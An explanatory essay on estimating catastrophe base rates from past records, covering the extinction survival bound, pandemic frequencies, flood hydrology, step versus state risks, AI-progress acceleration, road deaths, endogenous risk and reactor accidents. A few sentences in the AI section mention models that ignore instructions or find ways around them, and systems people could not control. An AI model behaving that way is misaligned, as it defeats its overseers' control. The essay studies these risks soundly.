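The final factor, which accounts for survival, is the same for every value of *P*, so it can't favor one value over another. Once we know how many eruptions there were, the fact that people survived them gives no further evidence about how often eruptions happen.

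The factor of 5.5 is calculated correctly, but it describes what survivors will tend to find in their past if the chance of an eruption is already known to be 1 in 2. Someone estimating risk instead knows the past and has to infer the chance. Planets with frequent deadly eruptions leave fewer survivors, so being alive is evidence that such eruptions are rare. That evidence exactly cancels the shortage of eruptions in survivors' records.

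Thomas applies the same reasoning to the survival bound, and the reasoning holds even if the waiting time is fixed. The chance that humanity lasts *t* years and has produced observers by then is exp(−*rt*) times the chance that observers appear within *t* years, given survival. The second factor doesn't depend on *r*. On this view, the original bound stands, and the error in the four models is treating the existence of observers as given instead of as part of the evidence.

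Crisford (2022) reaches a similar conclusion in *Against Anthropic Shadow* with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times out of 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you had, you would have no reason to prefer either gun for another round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive about once in 1,000 games. It would be very odd to ignore this difference because players who die can't observe the outcome.

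Eruptions that kill everyone also change how many people ever exist, and philosophers still dispute how someone should reason about being one particular person among them. Thomas argues in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021) that beliefs should normally match known chances, even when the outcome affects how many people exist. Crisford finds that the shadow can return if there are many inhabited planets and you treat yourself as a random draw only from observers at the same point in their planet's history. It isn't clear why anyone should choose that group, or how to define "the same point" for aliens.

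A small example suggests how little anthropic reasoning may change the estimate. In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, started by Rose (2024), a commenter named Trammell considered a planet whose yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 in 2 or 1 in 10. After one year of survival, ordinary reasoning lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%. If the world can last at most two years, two leading theories of how to reason about one's own existence also give 36%. Another commenter, Finnveden, found that adding a second planet raises the answer to 38.5% under one of the theories. A full anthropic shadow would leave the probability at 50%, but neither theory does.

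Thomas's argument seems essentially right to me, but the bound doesn't depend on it. Even if he is wrong, the constant-rate correction weakens the bound by less than a factor of two. Selection is a serious problem only if we also assume that observers could hardly have appeared earlier than they did.

### Other species and other catastrophes

Similar species do not die out much faster than the bound allows, which suggests that luck has not badly distorted humanity's record. The highest estimate for mammals that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 per year. Other estimates are lower, some by a large factor. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species (hominins are humans and their extinct close relatives) lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after correcting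 for gaps in the fossil record.

These figures are well below the limits from the 200,000-year record. The highest mammal rate is about 1.6 times the 1 in 870,000 limit from the genus *Homo*, which is another reason not to rely too heavily on that limit. The comparison is also imperfect because modern humans are unusually numerous, widespread and flexible in what they eat, which should make extinction less likely.

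Mass extinctions are rarer still. Geologists recognise five major ones in the past 541 million years, and including 13 smaller ones gives an average of one every 30 million years. Most of these happened long before anything like humans existed, so humanity's luck in surviving the past 200,000 years can't have affected that record much.

Super-eruptions are the only natural hazard in the paper whose frequency comes close to the limits. One every 17,000 years is slightly below the 1 in 14,000 limit, although the paper says it is above. It does exceed the 1 in 87,000 limit, but that limit applies to extinctions, and a super-eruption might not cause one. To keep the extinction risk within that limit, each super-eruption can have at most about a 20% chance of killing everyone. At this frequency, we would expect about 12 super-eruptions in 200,000 years. Humanity's survival can therefore limit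 how deadly a type of event could be, provided it has happened often enough.

### Which risks does the bound cover?

The most important restriction on the bound is that it covers only extinction risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history. Many natural risks probably have declined. Ord points out that humans spent about 130,000 of the past 200,000 years on one continent, where a regional disaster could have threatened all of them. People now live almost everywhere and grow many different crops.

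The bound also covers only extinction, while existential risk includes permanent disasters that leave survivors. The survival of hunter-gatherers for 200,000 years doesn't show whether an industrial civilisation would recover from a collapse. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, so if we treat its permanent worldwide loss as the event, the same formula at *L* = 0.1 excludes only rates above about 1 in 5,200 per year, or 1.9% per century.

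The bound is still useful when modern conditions can make a natural risk worse. Suppose someone claims that natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The purely natural risk is at most 1 in 14,000 on the strictest standard, so modern conditions must have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 if we use the 1 in 870,000 limit. Whoever makes the claim has to explain what could have had such a large effect, such as air travel or crowded farms. More generally, if a total risk is more than twice the natural limit, most of it must come from modern conditions.

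The bound covers only natural risks, so it doesn't directly limit the risk from hazards that people create from scratch. Ord notes that this doesn't show those risks are large. Surviving 2,000 centuries should lower anyone's initial estimate of the risk from asteroids, but nothing comparable lowers their estimate for engineered pathogens. Survival provides a little indirect reassurance if humans lasted because they are resilient, since resilience could also help in a human-made disaster, but none if they lasted because large asteroids rarely hit Earth.

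Physics experiments are a rare exception. Some people feared that collisions in particle accelerators might start a process that destroys the planet. Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in nature for billions of years, so the natural record is relevant to this risk, whereas nuclear arsenals and AI systems have no comparable record. Tegmark and Bostrom estimate an upper limit on the natural rate of such disasters, using a method meant to avoid selection effects. If the disasters were frequent, most civilisations would find themselves on planets that formed early, but Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom conclude that such disasters happen to a habitable planet at most about once per billion years. A safety report on one accelerator suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as the machine, which puts the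 machine's risk below one in a trillion per year.

### Short records

The survival formula also works for new hazards, but it sets much weaker limits. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. At *L* = 0.1, the highest extinction rate consistent with that record is 2.3 divided by 81, or about 2.8% per year. At that rate, the chance of extinction within a century is 94%. At the one-in-a-million standard, the record doesn't rule out even a rate of 17% per year.

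Adding the previous 200,000 years doesn't help. At *L* = 0.1 the yearly rates can add up to 2.3, and that whole total could have built up since 1945. A long low-risk past followed by 81 very dangerous years produces the same chance of survival as a small constant risk throughout.

For a technology that is five years old, such as a new kind of AI system, the survival record rules out almost nothing. The record is consistent with an annual extinction risk as high as 37%, or 94% by the stricter standard.

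| Record without the event | Highest yearly chance allowed at *L* = 0.1 | Chance over the next century at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 81 years | 2.8% | 94% |
| 12,000 years | 0.019% | 1.9% |
| 200,000 years | 0.00115% | 0.115% |

At this standard, a record without the event can't rule out a 90% chance of it over the next period of equal length. *Homo sapiens*' survival so far can't rule out a 90% chance of natural extinction in the next 200,000 years. This record is reassuring about the next century because a century is only 1/2,000 of it. The record for nuclear weapons is shorter than a century, so it can't provide the same reassurance.

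These numbers are not estimates of nuclear or AI risk. An extinction rate of 2.8% per year may be far too high, but showing that requires other evidence, such as how often crises have come close to nuclear war and how many people would survive such a war. For the survival record to exclude even a 1% yearly risk of extinction at *L* = 0.1, people would have to live with nuclear weapons for 230 years, until about 2175. Even then, the record would limit only the average risk over the period, not the risk in 2175.

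## What happens to a base rate when the hazard changes, as with pandemics?

The asteroid and eruption estimates assume that the hazard rate hardly changes within a human lifetime. That assumption is much less safe for natural pandemics. Historians know of many more large epidemics than geologists know of super-eruptions, but most of those epidemics struck people whose cities, farms and medicine were very different from today's. Counting them helps us estimate the current rate only to the extent that we know how those differences changed it.

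### A long record and a recent jump

When the hazard rate changes over time, *rt* in the constant-rate formula becomes a total, ∫ *r*(*s*) d*s*, where *r*(*s*) is the rate at time *s*. The survival bound limits only that total, so it barely constrains the rate in the latest century.

Suppose the risk of human extinction was either 1 in 10,000 per century for all of humanity's 2,000 centuries, or 1 in 10,000 per century until a hundred years ago, when it jumped to 1 in 6. The risk is the same in both cases for the first 1,999 centuries, so nothing that happened in those centuries can help us choose between the two cases. Humanity's chance of surviving the last century was 99.99% in the first case and 83.3% in the second, so its survival favours the constant rate by only 1.2 to 1.

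Someone who began by thinking the two histories equally likely should now give the jump a probability of 45%. If the risk stays at its latest level, their estimate of the risk over the next century is 7.6%, down from 8.3% before they took last century's survival into account. Nearly all of the 7.6% comes from the possibility that the jump was real. Humanity would have to survive about 13 centuries at the new level for the odds against the jump to reach 10 to 1, and if the risk is 1 in 6 per century, it has only a 9% chance of lasting that long.

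The forecast depends mostly on the starting probability. If it is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 2, the forecast for the next century drops to about 1 in 4,200. The survival record isn't enough to determine which starting probability is right, so the argument has to be about what changed a century ago and how dangerous the change was.

### Four centuries of epidemics

Epidemics provide better evidence than survival alone, because people lived to record them. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a worldwide dataset of large epidemics from 1600 onwards. They measured each epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. Dividing by population lets them compare a plague outbreak of the 1600s with an influenza pandemic that occurred when the world had many more people.

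Marani and colleagues then estimated the frequency of epidemics separately from their intensity. The number of epidemics per year varied widely over the four centuries, but the distribution of intensities stayed much the same. They could therefore pool all four centuries of data to estimate that distribution, which matters because very intense epidemics are rare, and still let the frequency change over time. They calculated the chance of an extreme epidemic in a given year by combining that year's frequency with the share of epidemics that are extreme.

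The most intense epidemic in the dataset is the influenza of 1918 to 1920. Since 1600, the chance of an epidemic at least that intense has ranged from 0.27% to just under 2% per year. If the lowest rate held for a century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be 24%, and at the highest rate it would be more than 80%. Marani and colleagues estimate that such an epidemic would now occur once every 400 years on average, with a 95% range of 332 to 489 years. That is a chance of 0.25% per year, or 22% per century.

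Today's rate is at the bottom of the historical range, and a forecaster who averaged the four centuries would overstate it. But Marani and colleagues calculate that the yearly probability could as much as triple in the coming decades, based on other researchers' estimates of how fast new diseases are emerging from animals as people alter the environment. At three times today's rate, the chance over a century would be 53%.

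The narrow 95% range doesn't account for every choice behind the estimate, such as the starting date. A dataset that begins in 1600 leaves out the Black Death, which killed a third or more of Europe's people in the 1300s and was far more intense than the 1918 influenza.

The probability of an epidemic falls slowly as its intensity rises, so epidemics much worse than any in the dataset are not much rarer. In a conference version of the study, the team estimated that a pandemic that kills most of the world's population now has an average recurrence time of less than 12,000 years, assuming a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. The 1918 influenza killed perhaps 1% to 5% of people alive. By the team's estimate, a pandemic at least ten times as deadly would be only about 30 times as rare.

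There is as much reason to doubt that figure as the extrapolated asteroid count, which was several times too low. No epidemic in the dataset came close to killing most people, and a curve that fits smaller epidemics might not fit one that large. Humanity's survival can't directly test the estimate either, because the estimate is for the present world. At one per 12,000 years, there would have been about 17 such pandemics since *Homo sapiens* appeared, but hunter-gatherers in small, scattered bands would have been much harder to infect all at once.

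### Has the natural rate gone up or down?

Marani and colleagues' low figure for today may seem to conflict with the common claim that pandemics are becoming more likely. David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, argued in a 2018 article, *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk*, that the historical rate is an uncertain guide to the present one. Travel, population density, farming and medicine have all changed greatly, and some of these changes raise the risk while others lower it.

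An infected passenger can now cross an ocean before feeling ill, so an outbreak that would once have died out in one valley can reach every continent. Dense cities give each infected person more people to infect. Large farms keep huge numbers of similar animals close together, where influenza viruses can spread and mix, although a smaller share of people now live alongside livestock. Medicine and sanitation mostly push the other way. Vaccines, antibiotics and clean water have nearly eliminated some of the diseases that fill the early part of the historical record. (Even here the effect is mixed, since heavy use of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria.)

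Modest disagreements about each change multiply into a large disagreement about the total. Suppose one expert thinks that travel and density have tripled the risk, farming has doubled it, and medicine has cut it to a quarter, which makes the risk 1.5 times what it was. A second expert estimates these factors at 2, 1.5 and one tenth, which makes it 0.3 times what it was. These numbers are invented, but neither set is absurd, and the two experts disagree about whether the risk has risen or fallen as well as by how much.

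More new diseases could be crossing from animals to people even as intense epidemics become rarer, if doctors and public health agencies are stopping more outbreaks before they grow. In that case, today's low rate of intense epidemics depends on treatments and surveillance that work, and it would be a poor guide to the risk from a new virus for which neither existed.

Some researchers simulate pandemics instead of relying only on a count of past ones. *Global health 2050*, a 2024 report on premature death, draws on work by Madhav and colleagues. They model the "spark", when a pathogen first infects people, separately from its later spread. Using historical and biological data, they simulate tens of thousands of possible pandemics. From these simulations, they estimate a 2% to 3% yearly chance of a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19, or one every 33 to 50 years.

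A plain count gives a similar figure. According to the report, none of the influenza pandemics or coronavirus outbreaks between 1918 and COVID-19 was nearly as deadly as COVID-19. That leaves two pandemics of that size in a little over a century, or just under 2% per year. This rate is inflated because the count starts at a pandemic, and it rests on only two events. Still, the agreement suggests that simulation doesn't change the estimate much for pandemics of this size. Simulation should help more with rarer pandemics, which have no past cases to count, but those estimates also depend more on its assumptions.

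### Sources that the old record could not contain

For most of the period since 1600, nobody could have released a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, because there were no laboratories that kept them. The old epidemics therefore give no information about how often this will happen. Recent decades give very little. (Many virologists suspect that the 1977 influenza came from a stored virus, and the origin of COVID-19 remains in dispute.)

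Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, estimate the yearly chance that one controversial type of research causes a global pandemic. They start with a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the yearly chance of such a pandemic from an accident in the United States at between 0.002% and 0.1%. They double this figure because Gryphon considered deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents, then multiply by four because they assume a quarter of this research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016% to 0.8% per year worldwide.

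The upper figure is 50 times the lower one. Held constant for a century, they give chances of 1.6% and 55%. If these pandemics were as severe as the 1918 influenza, adding them to Marani and colleagues' 0.25% would either leave the total almost unchanged or multiply it by about four. The 95% range for the natural rate stays within about 20% of the central estimate. When a new source of risk appears, most of the uncertainty can come from that source because it has no historical record.

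The multipliers also depend on decisions. The factor of four will change if research moves between countries, and the whole estimate will change if governments fund more of this work or stop it. The record doesn't help in estimating the chance of extinction, so forecasters rely on judgement. According to *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?*, participants at a 2008 conference on catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 0.05% from a natural pandemic and 2% from an engineered one.

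### How hydrologists repair a base rate

Engineers who build dams and flood defences have had to deal with changing rates for decades. They design for events such as the "100-year flood", a flow that a river has a 1% chance of exceeding in any year, which they traditionally estimate from past measurements of the river. In 2008 the hydrologist P. C. D. Milly and six colleagues declared in *Science* that "stationarity is dead". They argued that climate change was altering rainfall and river flow, so planners should stop assuming by default that these vary within a fixed range.

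Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, replied that stationarity is "immortal". Milly's group answered its critics in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"* (Milly, Betancourt and colleagues, 2015). Both sides nevertheless accept that any usable model must contain something that stays the same. Milly and colleagues write a river's flow as *Z* = *a* + *bz*, where *z* is random with fixed statistical properties, while *a* and *b* change over time. Marani and colleagues' treatment of epidemics has a similar structure, with a changing frequency and a fixed curve of intensities. The hydrologists disagree about whether anyone knows enough about *a* and *b* to improve on the old average.

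A forecaster who suspects that a rate has changed has three main options, and each makes the estimate noisier.

The simplest approach is to drop the old data and use a shorter window. Suppose a type of event had a constant frequency for 350 years, and then a frequency twice as high for the last 50. An estimate of the current rate from all 400 years is too low on average. An estimate from the last 50 years is right on average but is based on few events. The table compares the typical (root-mean-square) error of each estimate, as a share of the true current rate, assuming events happen independently.

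| Old frequency | Frequency in the last 50 years | Error using all 400 years | Error using the last 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per decade | 2 per decade | 45% | 32% |
| 1 per century | 2 per century | 51% | 100% |

The short window works better for the common event but much worse for the rare one, because 50 years contain one rare event on average and often none. For the rare event, the forecaster does better with the longer window, even though it includes data known to be out of date. This is a problem for anyone studying catastrophes, which are rare by definition.

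A second option is to keep all the data and fit a trend. With evenly spaced data, fitting a straight line instead of a flat average doubles the standard error of the estimate for the latest year. Extending the line into the future by half the length of the record makes the standard error 3.6 times that of the flat average. These figures assume that the true trend is a straight line, and the errors are larger if it isn't.

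The third option is to tie the rate to a cause that forecasters can measure, which statisticians call a covariate. Paved ground sheds water faster than fields do, so a hydrologist can estimate how floods will grow as a town expands, partly by looking at other rivers where towns have already expanded. This usually works better than using a trend alone because it uses knowledge about why the rate changes. But the forecaster has to predict the covariate too. Marani and colleagues' threefold increase is an estimate of this type, and it depends on how much further people change the environment in which animal diseases spread.

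Montanari and Koutsoyiannis accept that a model with a changing rate can reduce bias, but only if the modeller has correctly identified how the process changes. They object that the extra parameters increase the variance of the estimates, and that if the projections are unreliable, the bias can grow too. In their view, a modeller who knows that the process may change, but not how, should keep a stationary model with a wider spread. They illustrate this with a random quantity whose average also varies randomly. If the quantity has a standard deviation of 3 around its average, and the average has a standard deviation of 4, the combination behaves like a single stationary process with a standard deviation of 5.

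Milly and colleagues concede the point about variance but ask whether planners should ignore the effect of climate change "just because it is difficult to quantify". They also point out that widening the spread for the future departs from stationarity, because the future then has a different distribution from the past. This seems right, though it means the two sides disagree less than either title suggests.

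Their stronger argument is that a real trend is easy to miss. Rivers have natural decades-long runs of wet and dry years, and critics such as Matalas (2012), in *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity*, warned that these runs can look like a lasting change. A cautious statistician will therefore seldom reject stationarity on the data alone. But failing to detect a trend is weak evidence that there isn't one. Suppose the 100-year flood has become a 50-year flood. The chance of seeing none in the next 30 years falls only from 74% to 55%, so a flood-free 30 years favours the old rate by only about 1.35 to 1. Engineers who wait for clearer evidence may meanwhile design a dam for the old rate that has to last a century.

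Milly and colleagues also explain why climate change is harder to handle than dams or cities. Hydrologists have studied many river basins where people built a dam or cleared a forest, so they can test their methods on one basin and apply them to another. They can't do the same for global warming because there is only one Earth to observe. Milly and colleagues don't think anyone has found a replacement for stationarity yet.

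Pandemics fall between these cases. Epidemiologists can compare countries and centuries, but they have only one air-travel network and one recent expansion of biotechnology to learn from. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's condition is also harder to meet when the cause is a human decision. The physics of a warming atmosphere constrains projections for a river, at least for a given path of emissions, but nothing comparable constrains projections of how many laboratories will work on dangerous pathogens in 2060. The honest way to correct the base rate will often be to give a wider range that includes the old average.

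### Risks that accumulate and risks that come once

Every repair so far treats the hazard as a rate per year, which is the wrong measure for some hazards. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks, also known as transition risks. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it accumulates while that condition lasts. Asteroid risk is the standard example, since Earth is more likely to suffer an impact in 200 years than in 100. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and it ends when the move is complete.

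Bostrom compares a step risk to crossing a minefield, where the danger depends on how many steps you take and where you put your feet, so running twice as fast doesn't halve it.

Suppose a transition takes 20 years and carries a 10% total chance of catastrophe, or about 0.5% per year if the risk is spread evenly. Anyone who mistakes this for a state risk and extends it over a century will get 41%. The opposite mistake is also easy. If the hundred years before the transition passed without a catastrophe, a forecaster who extrapolates from them will predict almost no risk, when the true figure is 10%.

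State and step risks also call for different policies. Leaving a dangerous state sooner reduces the total risk, but hurrying through a dangerous step doesn't, and may increase it if people skip precautions. When a step would end a state risk, delaying the step prolongs exposure to that risk but allows more time to prepare. If the state risk is 0.1% per year, waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of risk, so on this measure the wait is worthwhile only if the extra preparation reduces the step's risk by more than that.

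For a step risk, the natural reference class is past transitions of the same kind. If there have been many, their failure rate is a good base rate, but the first transition of its kind has no such base rate, however long people wait before making it.

Many small steps in a row can look like a state risk. Each experiment with a dangerous pathogen carries a small chance of an escape, so the yearly rate of escapes is the number of experiments multiplied by the chance per experiment. If laboratories run twice as many experiments, the rate doubles, even if each one is as safe as before. Developing more capable AI could be a step risk or a state risk. It would be a step risk if the danger came from building the first system that people could not control, and a state risk if it came from living for years with powerful systems that occasionally fail. In the second case, the rate would change with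 every new generation of models.

### What faster AI progress does to a rate from earlier models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

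Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main measurement, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index for Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and the figure is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the case.

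A doubling in the speed of progress shortens the time a safety record stays relevant, but it doesn't necessarily double the risk. More capable models might follow instructions more reliably, or they might find more ways around them. Suppose a failure rate measured on one model remains a fair guide until capabilities have advanced by what used to be a year's progress. At twice the speed, it is out of date in six months. At 1.4 times the speed, it lasts about eight and a half months, and at three times, which METR would not find surprising, it lasts four.

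In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared sixteen weeks later, in November. At twice the old speed, sixteen weeks of progress is equivalent to about seven months of earlier progress.

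Recent experience with the obvious fix, fitting a trend to past progress, is discouraging. METR also estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of work for a human expert, before a model fails half the time. From 2019 to 2025 that length doubled a little less than twice a year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a forecast she made in January 2026, when the best model managed tasks of about five hours. The trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she raised her own guess to 24 because progress might have sped up. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, a gain that would have taken roughly eight months on the old trend. The 95% range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so the size of the jump is uncertain, but Cotra still concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative.

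The trend may also keep changing, because AI now contributes to the research that improves AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a response to METR's findings, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double overall progress. They would have to more than double their speed, because progress also depends on computing power and experiments. Simple assumptions give a factor of four to nine, and her estimate for today rises to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. The acceleration could compound if better models speed up researchers further, or level off if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. A curve fitted to past benchmark scores cannot distinguish well between these outcomes, since they differ mainly in what happens next. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes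 that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

People outside the companies have an additional problem because the best models are often unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when internal models are included. One could still argue from the public models alone that progress jumped once and then returned to its old rate. An outsider's reference class can therefore be a generation behind the systems that now pose the risk.

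Some AI failure rates are easy to re-estimate for each new model. If a model ignores an instruction once in every thousand tasks, a developer can run a hundred thousand tasks on its successor and estimate the new rate to within about 10%, at least for tasks like those in the test. This is equivalent to using the shorter window in the flood example, and it works because the failure is common. But for a catastrophe that no model has yet caused, the count is zero for every model. If the danger begins only above some level of capability, a record of zero below that level is consistent with a high risk above it.

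## When do past frequencies predict hazards that people create?

Car crashes depend on people's choices, yet one year's national total of road deaths is a good forecast of the next. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, puts American road deaths in 2025 at 36,640. A forecaster who repeated the previous year's total every year from 2015 to 2025 would have been wrong by about 5% on average and by 11% in the worst year.

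Road deaths in Great Britain have also been relatively stable over ten years, apart from the pandemic, according to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, provisional estimates* (2025). The final count for 2025 was 1,538, down 4% from 2024, according to the transport research company TRL (2026).

### Why road deaths are predictable

The first reason is that so many decisions are involved. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles in 2025, with one death for every 91 million miles. If deaths happened independently at a constant rate, the yearly total would typically differ from its average by about the square root of that average. For 36,640 deaths, that is about 190, or 0.5%. Places with fewer deaths tend to have larger percentage swings. NHTSA estimates that deaths rose by 26% in Hawaii in 2025 and fell by 47% in Washington, DC, while the national total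 fell by 6.7%.

Drivers' decisions are also mostly independent. One driver who texts at the wheel doesn't cause strangers in other cities to do the same. Weather, fuel prices and the economy affect many drivers at once, which helps explain why real totals change by several times 0.5% a year. But most of these shared conditions change slowly, as do roads, cars and driving habits.

Feedback on road safety is also fast. About 100 people die on American roads every day, so officials can notice a dangerous junction or a bad trend within months. Drivers learn from their own narrow escapes.

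The pandemic disturbed these conditions. In the second quarter of 2020, Americans drove about a quarter less than a year earlier, but deaths per mile rose by 31%. The two changes almost cancelled out, so the number of road deaths only fell from 9,193 to 9,164. As traffic returned, the total climbed, and in 2021 it was 19% higher than in 2019. In Great Britain, deaths fell along with traffic during the lockdowns. A forecaster couldn't have predicted from past totals that the same shock would push deaths up in one country and down in the other.

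### When people react to one another

Danielsson and Shin introduce endogenous risk with the example of London's Millennium Bridge, which shows what happens without independence. On its opening day, 10 June 2000, thousands of people crowded onto the footbridge, and within moments it swayed so violently that some clung to the rails. The bridge then closed for more than 18 months.

Each walker pushes sideways with a force of about 25 newtons, alternating left and right. If a thousand people step at random times, most of the pushes cancel, leaving a typical net force of about 800 newtons. If they all walk in step, the force is 25,000 newtons. That seems almost impossible without coordination, because if each person is equally likely to be on either foot at a given moment, the chance that a thousand independent walkers are all on the same foot is less than 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

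But the walkers' movements were not independent, because whenever a gust of wind moved the bridge, everyone adjusted their stance at the same moment to keep their balance. That pushed the bridge further, so they adjusted again, more strongly. Danielsson and Shin conclude that with enough people on a windy day, the chance of everyone falling into step is close to one. They expect this kind of risk wherever people react to their surroundings and their reactions change those surroundings.

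Tests after the closure showed a threshold at 156 people. Below that number, adding walkers hardly increased the bridge's movement, but ten more people increased it sharply. Even a thousand trouble-free crossings by groups of 100 would not have helped engineers predict what happened on opening day.

The stock market crash of 1987 involved similar feedback. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, a trading rule that limits losses by selling shares as prices fall. The rule works for one investor in a large market because someone else is usually willing to buy. But by 1987, investors were applying formal versions of it to around $100 billion, or 3% of the market. Between Wednesday 14 October and Friday 16 October, share prices fell by about 10%. The rule required roughly $12 billion of sales in response, but investors had completed only $4 billion by then.

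The rest was still pending when the market opened on Monday, and the Dow Jones index fell by almost 23% that day. Since share prices typically move by about 1% a day, a model that treated each sale as an independent event would have put the chance of such a fall at almost zero.

Quiet periods can contribute to the next crash. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013), in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, model a market in which banks and other financial firms may take only as much risk as their capital allows. When the firms have plenty of capital, they absorb shocks and keep prices steadier than the news alone would. Steady prices make assets look safe, so the firms borrow and buy more. After a large enough loss, they all have to sell at once. Forecasts that treat risk as coming only from outside the market therefore tend to be too low in calm times and too high during a crisis.

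### Multiplying probabilities that are not independent

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. The blogger titotal recounts in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that Silver divided the contest into six stages, gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, and multiplied the probabilities.

Multiplying is correct only if each figure is the chance of passing that stage *for a candidate who has passed all the earlier ones*. Suppose half the candidates are strong and pass each stage 90% of the time, and the other half are weak and pass 10% of the time. A random candidate has a 50% chance of passing the first stage, but one who passes it has an 82% chance at the second, because that candidate is probably strong. A random candidate's chance of passing all six stages is 27%.

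The same mistake can make a dangerous machine look safe. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) supposes that each has a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that 12 fail in the same year is about 1 in 100 billion. In 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them. If a wave that large arrives once in 1,000 years, the chance of losing the generators is at least 1 in 1,000 per year, and adding more generators in the wave's path won't reduce that risk.

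### Reactor accidents: few events in a changing industry

Nuclear engineers estimate accident rates with probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into steps, gives each a probability and combines them. A common measure is the chance of core damage per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). Core damage means that the fuel is damaged badly enough to endanger the public if the material it releases escapes. Other researchers divide the number of past accidents by the total reactor-years.

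Raju counts eight core-damage accidents at commercial reactors in 15,247 reactor-years through 2012. *How safe is nuclear power?* (Rose and Sweeting, 2016) counts core-melt accidents from a different list and gets a lower rate. Risk assessments predict even lower rates, including those in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, and *A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026).

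| Basis of the estimate | Chance per reactor-year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Makers' predictions for three newer designs | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million | Raju |
| Japanese utilities' risk assessments | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | Zheng and colleagues |
| Risk assessments of US reactors | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 250,000 | Siu and colleagues |
| World accidents (core melt) | 1 in 3,704 | Rose and Sweeting |
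| World accidents, with Fukushima's three reactors counted as one | 1 in 2,541 | Raju |
| World accidents, with Fukushima's three reactors counted separately | 1 in 1,906 | Raju |

At a rate of 1 in 10 million per reactor-year, the world's reactors should have had about 0.0015 core-damage accidents by 2012, so that rate is clearly too low for the reactors in the record. Raju finds that the prediction still conflicts with the record even if safety improved exponentially over time. But the accidents happened in older designs, and the lowest predictions are for newer ones. The newer designs could be much safer, though their makers can't base their confidence in this on experience.

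The American predictions fit the record better. Siu and colleagues count one core-damage accident in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in about 3,840 reactor-years. At their median predicted rate of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one accident in that time was 17%, so the accident hardly refutes the predictions.

Siu and colleagues object to using worldwide accident rates because this treats reactors as interchangeable, although they differ in design, location and regulation, and have changed over time. The choice of reference class makes a large difference. Published rates based on world accidents range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The highest comes from counting only boiling-water reactors with two types of containment and treating Fukushima's three accidents as independent, even though the same tsunami caused all three.

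The objection is much weaker for parts of a reactor. Pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to count the failures, and one pump's record is a reasonable guide to another's. The Commission found that recorded failure rates for components generally agreed with those in its risk assessments. Engineers have far less evidence about rare combinations of failures, or about initiating events that they left out of their assessments. Some assessments have excluded earthquakes and floods.

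The people making the predictions also have a stake in the results. Zheng and colleagues warn that if regulators set a very strict target, utilities may adjust their assessments, consciously or not, until the results meet it. Japanese utilities now estimate the chance of core damage from earthquakes and tsunamis to be between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion per reactor-year, 15 years after a tsunami damaged three cores.

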